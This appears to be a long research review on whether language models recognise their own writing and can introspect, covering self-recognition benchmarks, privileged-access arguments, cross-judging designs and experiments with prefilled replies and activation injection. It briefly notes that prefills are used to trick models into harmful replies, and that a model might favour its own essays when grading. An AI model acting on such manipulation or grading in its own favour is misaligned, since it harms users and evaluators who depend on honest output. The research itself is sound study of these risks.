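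To correct for models that always say "no", the paper also reports F1, which here combines the share of a model's claims that are right with the share of its own texts that it claims. All ten models scored below 30%. This is stronger evidence of poor recognition than the accuracy figures, but a model can raise its F1 without recognising its own text. The paper treats 10% as the score for guessing, while a model that claims every text gets 18%. GLM, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini had the higher F1 scores largely because they claimed many texts that other models had written.

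### Why nearly every text went to GPT or Claude

In their other task, Bai and colleagues listed all ten models and asked which one had written each text. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, so guessing at random or giving the same name every time would score 10%. The models scored 10.3% on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other.

The models did not guess at random, however. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a model from the GPT or Claude families, which had written only 40% of the texts. They therefore could not have scored above 42.3%, even if they had matched every text from those families to the right model and got every remaining answer right.

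The bias also distorts any measure of how well models recognise their own text. GPT-4.1 named itself as the author every time, so a test using only its own texts would have suggested perfect self-recognition. The six models outside the two families were together named in only 2.3% of all answers, so they could rarely have identified their own texts. Only four of the ten models named themselves even once on the long texts, and five on the short ones.

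In their recorded reasoning, the models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier models and credited them with well-written text, which suggests where the bias comes from. Davidson and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in models two generations older. GPT-5 once dismissed its own name on the list as fake, reasoning that GPT-5 had not come out yet. In another case, it noticed the phrase "not merely X but Y" in a text and attributed it to Claude. The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study and far more than Claude.

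When Bai and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" ten times, nine of the ten models named the right family every time, so an inability to name themselves doesn't explain the failures. GLM called itself Claude in half of its answers, and it also claimed nearly half of the texts in the yes-or-no task as its own. A model that identifies as Claude and rates Claude's writing highly might claim any well-written text.

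On the classification view, these are simply bad scores, to be fixed with a better rule or more training. The errors are more interesting than the scores on the demanding view, because the models' answers were based on beliefs about the world, namely which companies make good models, and not on what each model would write itself.

### "Which of the two are you?"

AwarenessBench, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, again uses humans as the alternative authors. In its "who" task, a model must say which of two labelled entities it is, and in its "groups" task, it must match new texts to the same two entities. Guessing scores 50% in both. The benchmark ran 1,200 trials on each of 18 models released between March 2024 and August 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

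Self-recognition is one of fifteen abilities in the benchmark. On most of them, the average model scores between 22% and 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Only two abilities are above that range, and neither involves recognising text. Guessing would score 50% on self-recognition, so the average model scores at most about 73%, and at least 61% if self-recognition falls within the usual range. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on all fifteen abilities.

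An average of this size is hard to interpret because the score combines both tasks. If they count equally, a model that matched styles perfectly but could only guess which entity it was would score 75%. Even a good score on the "who" task would need careful interpretation, because the other writer is always a person, and a model that knows it is an AI can choose whichever text sounds more like AI writing. The pair of tasks is still the neatest attempt so far to separate sorting from identity, but its results would be much more informative if the other writer were a second model.

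The comparison with human performance is weaker than it looks. Three people tried the self-recognition task in a pilot and got everything right, so Li and colleagues left it out of the main human study and gave every human group a score of 100%. The comparison covered only one other ability in their self-awareness category, so the large human lead they report there rests partly on a task that the 36 participants never took. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that people can remember what they wrote, while the models have no such memory to use.

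### How one ability can pass one test and fail another

The hidden-score model that Davidson and colleagues used to compare two-, three- and five-way choices also shows how much of the disagreement could come from scoring. Suppose a language model gives its own texts slightly higher hidden scores, on average, than other texts, with a strength of recognition, *X*, of 0.4. It would give its own text the higher score in 61% of pairs, the same as Llama's result on XSUM. The table shows how this language model would do in the yes-or-no test with ten authors, depending on how readily it answers "yes".

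| How readily it says "yes" | Own texts claimed | Other texts claimed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| only when the feeling is strong | 27% | 16% | 78% | 20% |
| about half the time | 58% | 42% | 58% | 22% |
| always | 100% | 100% | 10% | 18% |

The model's ability is the same in every row. Ackerman and Panickssery would count it as a success, but it would fail by the standards of Bai and colleagues however it answered. The ability barely affects accuracy. A model with no self-recognition that said "yes" to a random 16% of the texts would score 77%, one point less than the model in the second row. The yes-or-no results for the ten models are therefore compatible with either no self-recognition or a weak ability like Llama's.

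Scoring doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because the models were also compared with different writers. Nine-tenths of the texts in the ten-model test came from other assistants, while Llama succeeded with single texts only when telling its own writing from human writing. The studies largely agree where they overlap. When the texts were of equal length, Llama had little or no ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models, and the ten models could not do it either.

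When models fail to recognise their own text, a lack of evidence in the texts is unlikely to be the only reason. Simple classifiers can often use a model's internal states to separate its texts from others, even when the model's own answers are no better than guesses. The models seem unable to use these differences to identify which text is theirs. The information that it is an assistant helps a model distinguish its text from a person's, but not from another assistant's.

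## Must the model do better than an outside observer?

If GPT-5 can pick out Claude's writing as well as Claude can, Claude's being the author seems to make no difference to the task. For this reason, researchers who study *introspection*, the ability to find out about one's own states, often require more than a correct answer. They require *privileged access*, roughly a way of learning about oneself that works better than anything an outsider could do with as little effort. The work described below concerns other kinds of self-knowledge, so applying it to authorship is a reconstruction. If the requirement holds for authorship, a model could label every text correctly and still fail to meet it, because an outsider might do equally well.

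### The sleeper and the thermometer

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "lightweight" definition of introspection proposed by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan. Under it, a model introspects whenever it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms and a causal process links the state or mechanism to the description. Comşa and Shanahan give the example of a model that writes a sentence about elephants, then judges from the sentence whether its temperature setting is high or low. A correct answer counts as introspection because the setting affects the sentence and the sentence affects the answer.

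Song and colleagues object to the lightweight definition with an example about body temperature. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the reading, which caused the report, so the definition counts this as introspection, even though anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

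Song and colleagues themselves define introspection as any process that reveals an AI's internal states more reliably than an outsider without special knowledge of the situation could discover them at the same computational cost or less. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Computational cost means the amount of computation, so an outsider with slower hardware is not at a disadvantage. They add that one might want to exclude very low-level states, since a shortcut for reading off the value of a single neuron would hardly be introspection.

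### Asking models for their temperature

Song and colleagues repeated the elephant test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two of Google's Gemini models. They asked each model to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), and then to judge whether its temperature was "HIGH" or "LOW". They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often when the sentence was about an invented creature.

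In the second experiment, the researchers took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and had all four models judge each writer's temperature from the request and the sentence. They then compared a model's reflection on a sentence it had just written with its judgement of its own sentences in a fresh conversation, and with other models' judgements. Self-reflection was no more accurate than judgement by a different model, and neither was better than guessing. Song and colleagues conclude that the models were relying on general knowledge of what high- and low-temperature sentences look like.

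Comparing the models with outsiders adds little here, because models that score at chance on their own sentences have no useful access to their temperature, privileged or otherwise. It is more surprising that they scored so badly. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the setting shows only in the words. But a model that compared each token with its own first choice would find a perfect match at temperature 0 and many mismatches at temperature 2. An outsider without the model's probabilities could not make this comparison. The models apparently had the information they needed for privileged access and didn't use it. Recognising one's own writing by its likelihood would require much the same comparison.

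### Predicting one's own behaviour

Experiments in which models predict their own behaviour give better evidence of privileged access. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models, for example, what the second letter of their answer would be if they were asked to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. In a separate conversation, the researchers gave it the list and compared its answer with the prediction.

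The models in this study are now old. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of prompts, and tested it on six other sets. They also fine-tuned other models on the same behaviour and asked them to predict the first model's behaviour.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model's predictions |
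|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted its own behaviour better than the other could, so a difference in general ability can't explain this advantage. More data didn't help the outsider much, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Telling GPT-4o that it was predicting another model raised its accuracy on GPT-4 by less than one point. But the advantage was not universal, and for GPT-3.5 it was only 0.8 points.

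Binder and colleagues also changed a model without giving it new labels, as in the test proposed earlier for authorship, but they tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. This changed its behaviour on other prompts too. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had memorised a profile of itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour. The results were similar for GPT-4 but weaker for GPT-3.5 and Llama.

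Binder and colleagues suspect that the models do this by *self-simulation*, working out internally what they would answer and then reading off the property in question, such as the second letter. This would explain why they did so badly on longer outputs. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. In earlier experiments, most models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether a film review would be positive.

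Training in self-prediction did not make GPT-4o better at self-knowledge in general. Binder and colleagues tested the trained model on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which includes tasks on recognising one's own writing and is the source of the SAD texts in Ackerman and Panickssery's study. The model scored 0.48 overall, compared with 0.49 for a version trained on similar tasks that didn't require self-prediction. Its score rose clearly only on predicting its own next tokens, from 0.26 to 0.41, but that is nearly the task it had been trained on. The paper gives no separate score for self-recognition, which may have improved or worsened slightly without a visible effect on the overall score.

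Recognising its own text should be easier for a model than self-prediction in one respect, because the model is given the text and doesn't have to imagine it. As it reads, it also computes a prediction for every next token. But those predictions are hard for it to use. In a transformer, the final layer's prediction goes to the surrounding software, and the computation at later tokens can draw only on earlier layers. To answer from its own likelihoods, the model would have to form each prediction before the final layer, compare it with the token that follows, and keep a running tally until the question comes. Ordinary text prediction doesn't obviously require such a tally.

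### What the outsider is allowed to do

Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access. But an outsider who can query Llama could find the second letter of its answer by giving it the list of animals and reading the output. This takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict itself. The outsider would also be right almost every time, because Binder and colleagues measured behaviour at temperature 0, while Llama's own predictions were right 48.5% of the time. Llama therefore has privileged access only compared with an outsider who must predict its answer without querying it.

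*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a similar point about another experiment, in which models reported how much weight they gave to various features when making choices. The models had an advantage over an observer confined to one conversation, but not over one who could sample many of their choices and estimate the weights. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by specifying the observer. It defines a model as having *strict privileged access* to a quantity if the model's internal states encode the quantity and make it available to the model, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it.

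An ordinary transformer has no internal record of having written a text, so the relevant quantity for judging authorship is the likelihood it assigns to the text, which its weights determine. How much better the model could do than an outside observer depends on what the observer has access to.

| What the outsider has | How it could estimate M's likelihood for a text | M's possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
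| only the text | it can't, beyond guessing | large |
| many samples of M's writing | by learning M's style | smaller with more samples |
| permission to question M | by sampling M's next token repeatedly | lower cost |
| M's weights | exactly, by running M on the text once | none |

In the example of the three openings, an outsider who knows nothing about M or Q can only guess, while M can score 70% from its own probabilities. An outsider who has counted the openings in a few hundred replies from each source would also score about 70%. Counting whole replies does not work for longer texts, because almost every reply is different. The training-free method needed 1,000 samples per position, so a text of 100 tokens would take 100,000 samples, whereas M has to read the text only once. A small classifier trained on M's style would take far less compute to run, so M's advantage over this outsider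 may depend on whether the resources used to train the classifier are counted.

M has no such advantage over someone who has its weights. That person can run M on the text with the same amount of computation and get the exact likelihood, while M still has to turn whatever it has computed into a "yes" or "no". The outsider could also run a copy of M, ask it whether M wrote the text, and get M's own answer. If Song and colleagues' definition allowed this, no model could do better than an outsider, and so no model could introspect. Their exclusion of "special knowledge" presumably has to rule out running a copy.

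Even compared with an outside observer who has only the text, M has privileged access to just one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio: the text's likelihood under M, but not its likelihood under Q.

### Cross-judging

In a *cross-judging* experiment, several models write replies to the same requests and every model judges every reply. This tests whether model A picks out A's texts better than model B does. Song and colleagues' second temperature experiment has this design. Bai and colleagues' naming task comes close to it for authorship, but the models' answers are biased towards GPT and Claude, so the task can't show much about whether models have an advantage in recognising their own texts.

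In a fair version, researchers would have to show B whose texts to look for. Asking B "Did Claude write this?" partly tests what B has learned about Claude. Researchers could instead give A and B the same labelled examples of A's writing, as Binder and colleagues did with behaviour. If A still did better, it would have to be using something that B lacked.

The other texts should come from a third writer. If each pair contained one text by A and one by B, B could find A's text by ruling out its own. B's success would then depend on recognising its own text, the ability that the comparison is meant to isolate in A.

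Judges also differ in general skill. Suppose two models judge pairs of texts, with each pair containing one text by the model named at the top of the column and one by a third writer:

| Judge | Finding A's texts | Finding B's texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% |
| B | 65% | 70% |

A beats B by 15 points on A's texts, but it also beats B by five points on B's texts, so much of its lead comes from being better at the task in general. The two models average 75% on their own texts and 70% on each other's, which leaves a self-advantage of five points. Song and colleagues' definition sets a harder test for B. B has no privileged access if A can recognise B's texts better with the same amount of computation, even though B recognises its own texts more easily than A's.

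Similarities between the models can also hide a self-advantage. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Masked by Consensus* when testing whether models have private information about which questions they will answer correctly. They recorded the internal states of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models as each read the same questions, then trained simple classifiers to predict one model's success from either its own states or another model's.

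On the full set of questions, having the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But any two models had the same result, success or failure, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so signs in Gemma's states that Gemma would succeed were good evidence that Llama would too. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same classifiers only on questions where the two models' results differed, the classifier with the model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no such advantage in mathematics.

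The advantage on factual questions was small. In a further comparison that added a larger Qwen model, the advantage was 1.5 to 3.4 points on two of the factual datasets, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. The classifiers also had access to internal states, so the result concerns what information those states contain and doesn't show that the models could report it.

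The same problem is likely to arise with authorship. Two assistants with similar training will often assign high likelihood to the same sentences, so B could identify many of A's texts by choosing whichever text is more likely under B. To expose a difference, researchers could look separately at the pairs where A and B assign the higher likelihood to different texts. They would need to include all of these pairs, even those where A assigns the higher likelihood to the wrong text, because leaving those out would guarantee that A's likelihoods did better than B's.

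### Does an advantage amount to introspection?

Even if A won a fair cross-judging experiment, Singh and colleagues would not call this introspection in the strong sense that interests them. They hold that introspection requires both privileged access and *second-order computation*, meaning that the report must come from a second-order representation. A first-order representation concerns the task, such as whether a film review is positive. A second-order representation concerns a first-order one, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

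They compare this to a feature of some programming languages called reflection. An ordinary program uses the values stored in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model always uses its internal states, just as any program uses its memory. When it judges that a review is positive, the judgement comes from those states, but nobody would call that introspection.

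Accuracy alone can't establish second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might detect tampering very reliably, but it wouldn't be introspective.

Singh and colleagues found something like this in experiments where a researcher adds a concept to a model's activations and asks whether it notices an injected "thought". They added trials that left the activations alone and instead used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with the concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of the trials with real injections and in none of the ordinary trials, which looks like a weak ability to detect tampering. But it also reported one in 48.5% of the trials where only the prompt had changed, so it was apparently responding to something unusual, whether in its activations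 or in the prompt.

In their view, self-simulation provides privileged access without second-order computation. A model that works out its answer and reads off the second letter uses its first-order computation of the answer, and it doesn't need to represent that computation as its own.

A model that recognised its writing by likelihood could work in the same way. If low surprise directly made it more likely to answer "yes", it would have an advantage over an outsider who saw only the text, but its answer would only signal that the text was familiar. Singh and colleagues suggest separating the cue from what the model supposedly represents. For authorship, one could test the model on a famous speech it has memorised, which is unsurprising but not its own, and a reply it wrote at a high temperature, which is surprising but its own. If the model attributed the speech to itself but not the reply,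 it would be tracking familiarity. The opposite answers would be better evidence, though still not proof, because the model might have learned from its training data who gave the speech. Singh and colleagues would also want evidence that the model uses the same representation for other purposes, such as hedging or correcting itself.

They distinguish second-order computation from knowing where something came from. A model could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, and it could identify a source correctly from a first-order cue. The requirement is therefore better suited to asking how a model reaches its verdict than to asking whether it can tell which texts are its own.

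### Knowing one's own handwriting

People recognise their own handwriting by looking at it, and we count this as recognition even though a forensic examiner might do it more reliably. One can reply to the demand for privileged access in the same way: a model recognises its own text if it correctly identifies the text as its own, even if it relies on outward evidence and an outsider does just as well. This reply is a reconstruction, but Gallup's mirror test supports it. The chimpanzee has to connect the image with its own body, even though the experimenter can see the dot on its forehead better than it can.

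Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that genuine introspection is immune to *error through misidentification*, meaning that one can't be wrong about whose state it is. Someone who feels hungry may wonder whether the feeling is really hunger, but not whether it is someone else's. Zakharova argues that language models' self-reports lack this immunity because they rest on public text, which could equally support a judgement about another system. Recognising one's handwriting lacks it too, since a woman can mistake her sister's shopping list for her own. The reply must therefore concede that, on Zakharova's account, recognising one's handwriting isn't introspection, though it is still recognition.

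Requiring an advantage over outsiders also has the odd consequence that a model can lose its privileged access without changing at all. Suppose that A recognises its own texts 80% of the time and the best outsider using the same amount of compute manages 70%. If somebody then releases a small detector that scores 85%, A no longer has privileged access. Song and colleagues could accept this, because their interest is practical. They value introspection because it would let people do without external evaluators, and anyone who had the detector would no longer need to ask A.

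Whether privileged access matters therefore depends on what one wants to know. A's answer is useful to an auditor trying to find out who wrote a report only if it adds something to the available detectors. But a developer may worry that A will favour its own essays when grading, or notice that someone has inserted text into its transcript, and an outsider's accuracy is irrelevant to those risks. A model that recognises its own texts 80% of the time can cause either problem even if a detector would be right 95% of the time.

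Requiring privileged access changes the dispute about classification less than requiring second-order computation would. To test for privileged access, the experimenter still needs texts with known authors and still counts correct answers, but now compares A's score with those of other judges. Comparing scores could not show second-order computation, because a familiarity alarm could give the same answers as a model that represented its own states.

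## Can a model tell its own words from inserted ones while it is writing?

A language model reads each token it has written before choosing the next, so it could notice immediately if a word was not the one it had been about to use. Most of the tests described so far give the model a finished text in a new conversation. In the experiments below, researchers instead alter the conversation while it is under way, then look at how the model continues or ask it what happened. Large chat models treat inserted words differently from their own, and some can report that a reply was tampered with. It is harder to show that they track where the words came from, because inserted words also tend to be unexpected.

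### More confident on their own answers

The main measurement in *From Simulation to Enaction* doesn't involve asking a model who wrote a text. Five chat models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" Each model then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn, while the researchers recorded the entropy of its prediction at every token. Every model had the lowest entropy, meaning it was most confident, on its own answers. One model's unusually predictable prose can't explain this result, because all five would then have been most confident on that model's answers.

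The researchers also showed Llama 3.1 70B the answers in a user's turn and with no chat formatting. Its own answers still had the lowest entropy, though the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed no such gap, but it hadn't written any of the answers, which weakens the comparison.

A test on OLMo-3 avoids this problem by having each checkpoint read its own text. The model's developers published checkpoints from each stage of its training. The base checkpoint showed almost no gap. A gap appeared after the model was trained to imitate example replies, but only in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere, this checkpoint was less confident on its own text than on other models'. The next stage trained the model to favour the better of two replies, and entropy was then lower on its own text in all three formats. A final stage, which rewarded correct answers, widened the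 gap.

The first two of these training methods use text that the model being trained did not write. A model can therefore become more confident on its own text without being trained on it. This counts somewhat against Ackerman and Panickssery's suggestion that Llama learned to recognise its style from exposure to its own output, although being confident on a text is different from claiming to have written it.

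The advantage also depended on model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed no advantage on their own text, while those with about 70 billion showed one of 0.1 to 0.4 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, and a coin toss has 0.69 nats.) The abstract describes a three- to fourfold difference across size classes, which doesn't fit the result for the smallest models. Llama showed a larger gap, with a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, but these texts differ in format and subject as well as author.

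### Is this recognition, or only prediction?

A model may have lower entropy on its own text without recognising it. Suppose that M, in the earlier example, predicts the next word with an entropy of 0.5 nats after "Certainly", 1 nat after "Sure" and 2 nats after "Well", an opening it seldom uses and has had little practice at continuing. Its entropy then averages 0.8 nats on its own replies and 1.4 on Q's, because Q opens with "Well" half the time. This difference arises because M is more confident after the openings it usually writes, and it doesn't require M to compare the text with its own writing.

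*From Simulation to Enaction* also contains evidence of something more active. The researchers measured how a single word changes a model's confidence:

1. The model reads a fixed text and predicts the next token. The entropy of this prediction is *H*.
2. The researchers add one token, which may be the model's favourite or one it thought unlikely. The token's surprise, *S*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.
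3. The model predicts the token after that, and this prediction has a new entropy, *H′*.

Entropy is the surprise a model should expect on average, so *S* − *H* is how much more surprising the token was than expected. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The slope *a* was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model reading web pages and the base model reading web pages. The constant β was near zero on web pages but strongly negative in chat. As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.5, β is −0.1 and *H* is 1 nat. A token with a surprise of 1.4 nats would raise the entropy to 1.1 nats, while a token with the expected surprise of 1 nat would lower it to 0.9.

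When a model samples its own reply at temperature 1, surprise equals entropy on average, so the first term averages out to zero and only β lowers the entropy. Inserted words are usually more surprising than the model's own would have been, which pushes the entropy back up. However, all the chat measurements come from the very start of a reply, where the first word often settles how the sentence will go, so some of the fall in entropy attributed to chat may be due to that position.

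The researchers also found patterns in the model's activations that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise patterns made the model less confident about the next token, and pushing them towards the low-surprise patterns made it more confident. Pushing them towards patterns that tracked entropy itself had almost no effect.

In another test, the same chat model read conversations in which the assistant's replies were either its own or a Qwen model's. The patterns for surprise and entropy pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the two cases, so the activations did depend in some way on whose replies they were. But the Qwen model had only 3 billion parameters, so its replies may have differed from Llama's in quality as well as authorship.

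M did not register that a word was unexpected in the example. Doing so would be a useful part of self-recognition, but on its own it only detects unexpected words, regardless of who wrote them.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on the two kinds of text that Singh and colleagues' proposed test calls for, memorised passages and the model's own high-temperature writing. The model read short passages and had to attribute each to "Me" or "Someone else". For its own news summaries, written at ordinary temperatures, the probability of "Me" was 0.85 to 0.88. For well-known passages, such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, it was near zero, even though Llama's predictions had very low entropy on them. The probability also fell sharply for the model's own summaries written at a temperature of 2.5 or more.

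Llama classified neither as its own, so low entropy alone doesn't make it classify a text as its own, and it fails to recognise its own text in some conditions. The caveat about famous texts still applies, since Llama may simply have learned who wrote the Declaration.

### Comparing the words with a plan

A model can also notice an inserted passage because it had intended to say something else. *From Simulation to Enaction* sampled 50 replies from a chat model to each of eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The chat model returned to the same few topics much more often than the base model did, which suggests that it had more or less settled on a topic before writing its first word.

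Next, they began the chat model's reply with "Haggis is", after either a request to describe haggis or an open request to think of a food. The model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open request, where haggis was not the topic it would have chosen. (One sentence in the body of the paper gives the opposite direction, but the abstract and the figure's caption both give this one.) The inserted words came from the model's own output in both cases. The difference depended on whether they fitted the request, so it is an effect of the plan and not of who wrote the words.

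The researchers told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the question, review its answer, and then state explicitly whether it had been prefilled.

They then changed the plan without changing the transcript. They replaced the stored results for one request in Llama's key-value cache with those for another. In one version, Llama had freely chosen a food and correctly reported no prefill. After they swapped in the stored results for the request about haggis, it reported that its own answer was prefilled. They could produce this false alarm in all eight subject areas, but in only five when the swap began at the first token of the reply.

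The reverse also worked. When the researchers really had prefilled the reply with haggis, swapping in the results for the haggis request made Llama accept the words as its own. Across the five subject areas they tested, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth. They had picked these areas because Llama reliably detected short prefills there, so the figures don't show how often it would detect a prefill in general.

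The swap still worked when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. Llama therefore seems to compare the reply with its plan only when it has to give a verdict. The comparison doesn't use the patterns that track surprise. When the researchers split the change caused by the swap, the part along those patterns left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect.

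Surprise may still influence other judgements about authorship. In G.'s experiments, pushing Llama's activations along an entropy-related direction at the tokens before a summary raised its probability of claiming human-written summaries as its own from 0.16 to 0.71. Pushing only at the summary's tokens never made it claim one. This looks more like a bias towards answering "Me" than a change in how Llama processes the text.

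Llama's explanations of its verdicts are a poor guide to how it reaches them. In one published transcript, it said a reply about the colour blue was prefilled because the first sentence seemed "more poetic than my usual tone". The instructions had told it to look for changes of style, but the swaps reversed the verdict without changing the reply, by altering only the model's stored representation of the request.

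This kind of check detects departures from a plan, so it would miss an inserted passage that matched the plan, as the replay argument predicts. It should also mistake the model's own reply for an inserted one when random sampling picks a topic to which the model had assigned a low probability.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found signs of a similar check in Claude. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, and Claude typically called it an accident.

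Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but while Claude was reading the sentence, before "bread" appeared, he added to its activations the pattern that normally goes with the idea of bread. Claude became more likely to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern only after the word had appeared did not have this effect. He also used patterns for unrelated words as controls, and measured the effect of the matching pattern against whichever control produced fewer apologies.

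Lindsey concludes that Claude consults a record of what it was about to say, instead of rereading the sentence and working out what it would have answered. These two explanations are hard to separate completely, because the added pattern might have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread. A model that reread the sentence would then also find the word reasonable. Lindsey checked whether Claude could still copy out the sentence, which guards against the crudest version of this problem.

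The trials used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Of the nine publicly released Claude models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect. But these trials can't show how accurately Claude tells its own words from inserted ones, because Claude hadn't chosen the word in any of them. A model that called everything it said an accident would have answered every trial correctly until Lindsey added the pattern. The scoring also favoured finding an effect, since he didn't count a reply as an apology if Claude first claimed the word and then backed away from the claim.

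The success rate of about 20% in the same paper comes from a different experiment, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name an idea that Lindsey had added to its activations. It did this best when he added the idea about two-thirds of the way through the network. The effect on prefilled words peaked just past halfway, and there was none at the later layer. The two abilities therefore probably use different mechanisms, so success at one is weak evidence about the other.

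Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable, and he doesn't claim to have shown directly that Claude represents its own states, which it must do to meet the second-order requirement. But his results help explain why a model might develop such a check. People often use prefills to trick models into harmful replies, and developers train models to resist this. Noticing that a reply has departed from what it planned would help a model recover.

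### Who thought of the word?

Psychologists use the term *reality monitoring* for the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human test of this ability for six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials, the user supplied a pair of words and the model copied the second. In others, the user supplied only the first word and the model made up the second. The model was later asked whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

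The model writes the second word in both kinds of trial. Witkowski's rule assigns each token to whoever produced it, so a copied word would count as the model's own. But reality monitoring is about who thought of the word, which the role label on the model's turn doesn't show.

In the first experiment, the question came during the trial, either in the same turn or a few turns later. All six models correctly identified every word they had made up. They did less well on the words the user had supplied. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.4% on these in the single-turn version and 100% in the multi-turn version, where Gemma 3 12B scored only 47.9%.

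Some of these errors began before the model was asked who supplied the word. Gemma 3 12B failed to copy the supplied word in 63.2% of the single-turn trials, and if a model has replaced the user's word with its own, the question of who supplied it no longer has a clear answer. Spreading out the steps cut these copying errors to 10.4%. But copying errors can't explain all the mistakes, because even where Gemma had copied correctly, its accuracy about the source fell from 100% to 53.5%.

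The second experiment was closer to a memory test. Within a single conversation, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs and then answered questions about their sources. In half of the runs, it also received feedback on its answers.

| | Supplied words | Made-up words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Ranjan and colleagues describe the first row as showing an advantage for supplied words, the reverse of the first experiment. Most of that advantage probably comes from a habit of answering "external". Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B misidentified every word it had made up in 376 of its 400 runs. Feedback removed the imbalance on average, but the overall score hardly changed.

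The researchers also calculated *d′*, which measures how well a judge separates two sources, corrected for any bias toward one answer. Without feedback, *d′* was near zero for most of the models. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, with a *d′* of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. An unbiased judge with those values would be right about 84% and 79% of the time.

With feedback after 10 pairs, Gemma 3 12B had a *d′* of −0.95, which means that it separated the two sources but tended to swap their labels. Reversing all its answers could give about 68% accuracy. This result shows that sorting texts by source is different from knowing which group is one's own.

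Feedback raised Llama's *d′* after 10 pairs to 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. Its right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones in only about a third of comparisons.

These failures are more basic than the failure to detect a well-chosen prefill. Nobody had tampered with the conversation, and each supplied word had appeared in a user's message before the model copied it. A program could have answered every question by searching the transcript. The researchers left the maximum text length at the software's default, and if that was too short for the longer conversations, the early pairs would have been cut off. But Llama 3.3's results suggest that the evidence was usually available to the models.

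### A mark that follows the role

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what a role label does inside 25 open models. They wrote 150 short, neutral texts and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, which developers use for instructions. Because the wording stayed the same, any difference in how a model handled a text had to come from the role and its formatting.

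They used the term *self-index* for the difference they were looking for. For each layer of the network, they measured the distance between the activations for the user and system versions of a text, then divided it by the average distance from the assistant version to the other two. A small ratio means that the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. In Qwen3.8-27B the ratio was already 0.26 after the first layer. By their criterion, 13 of the 25 models had a self-index.

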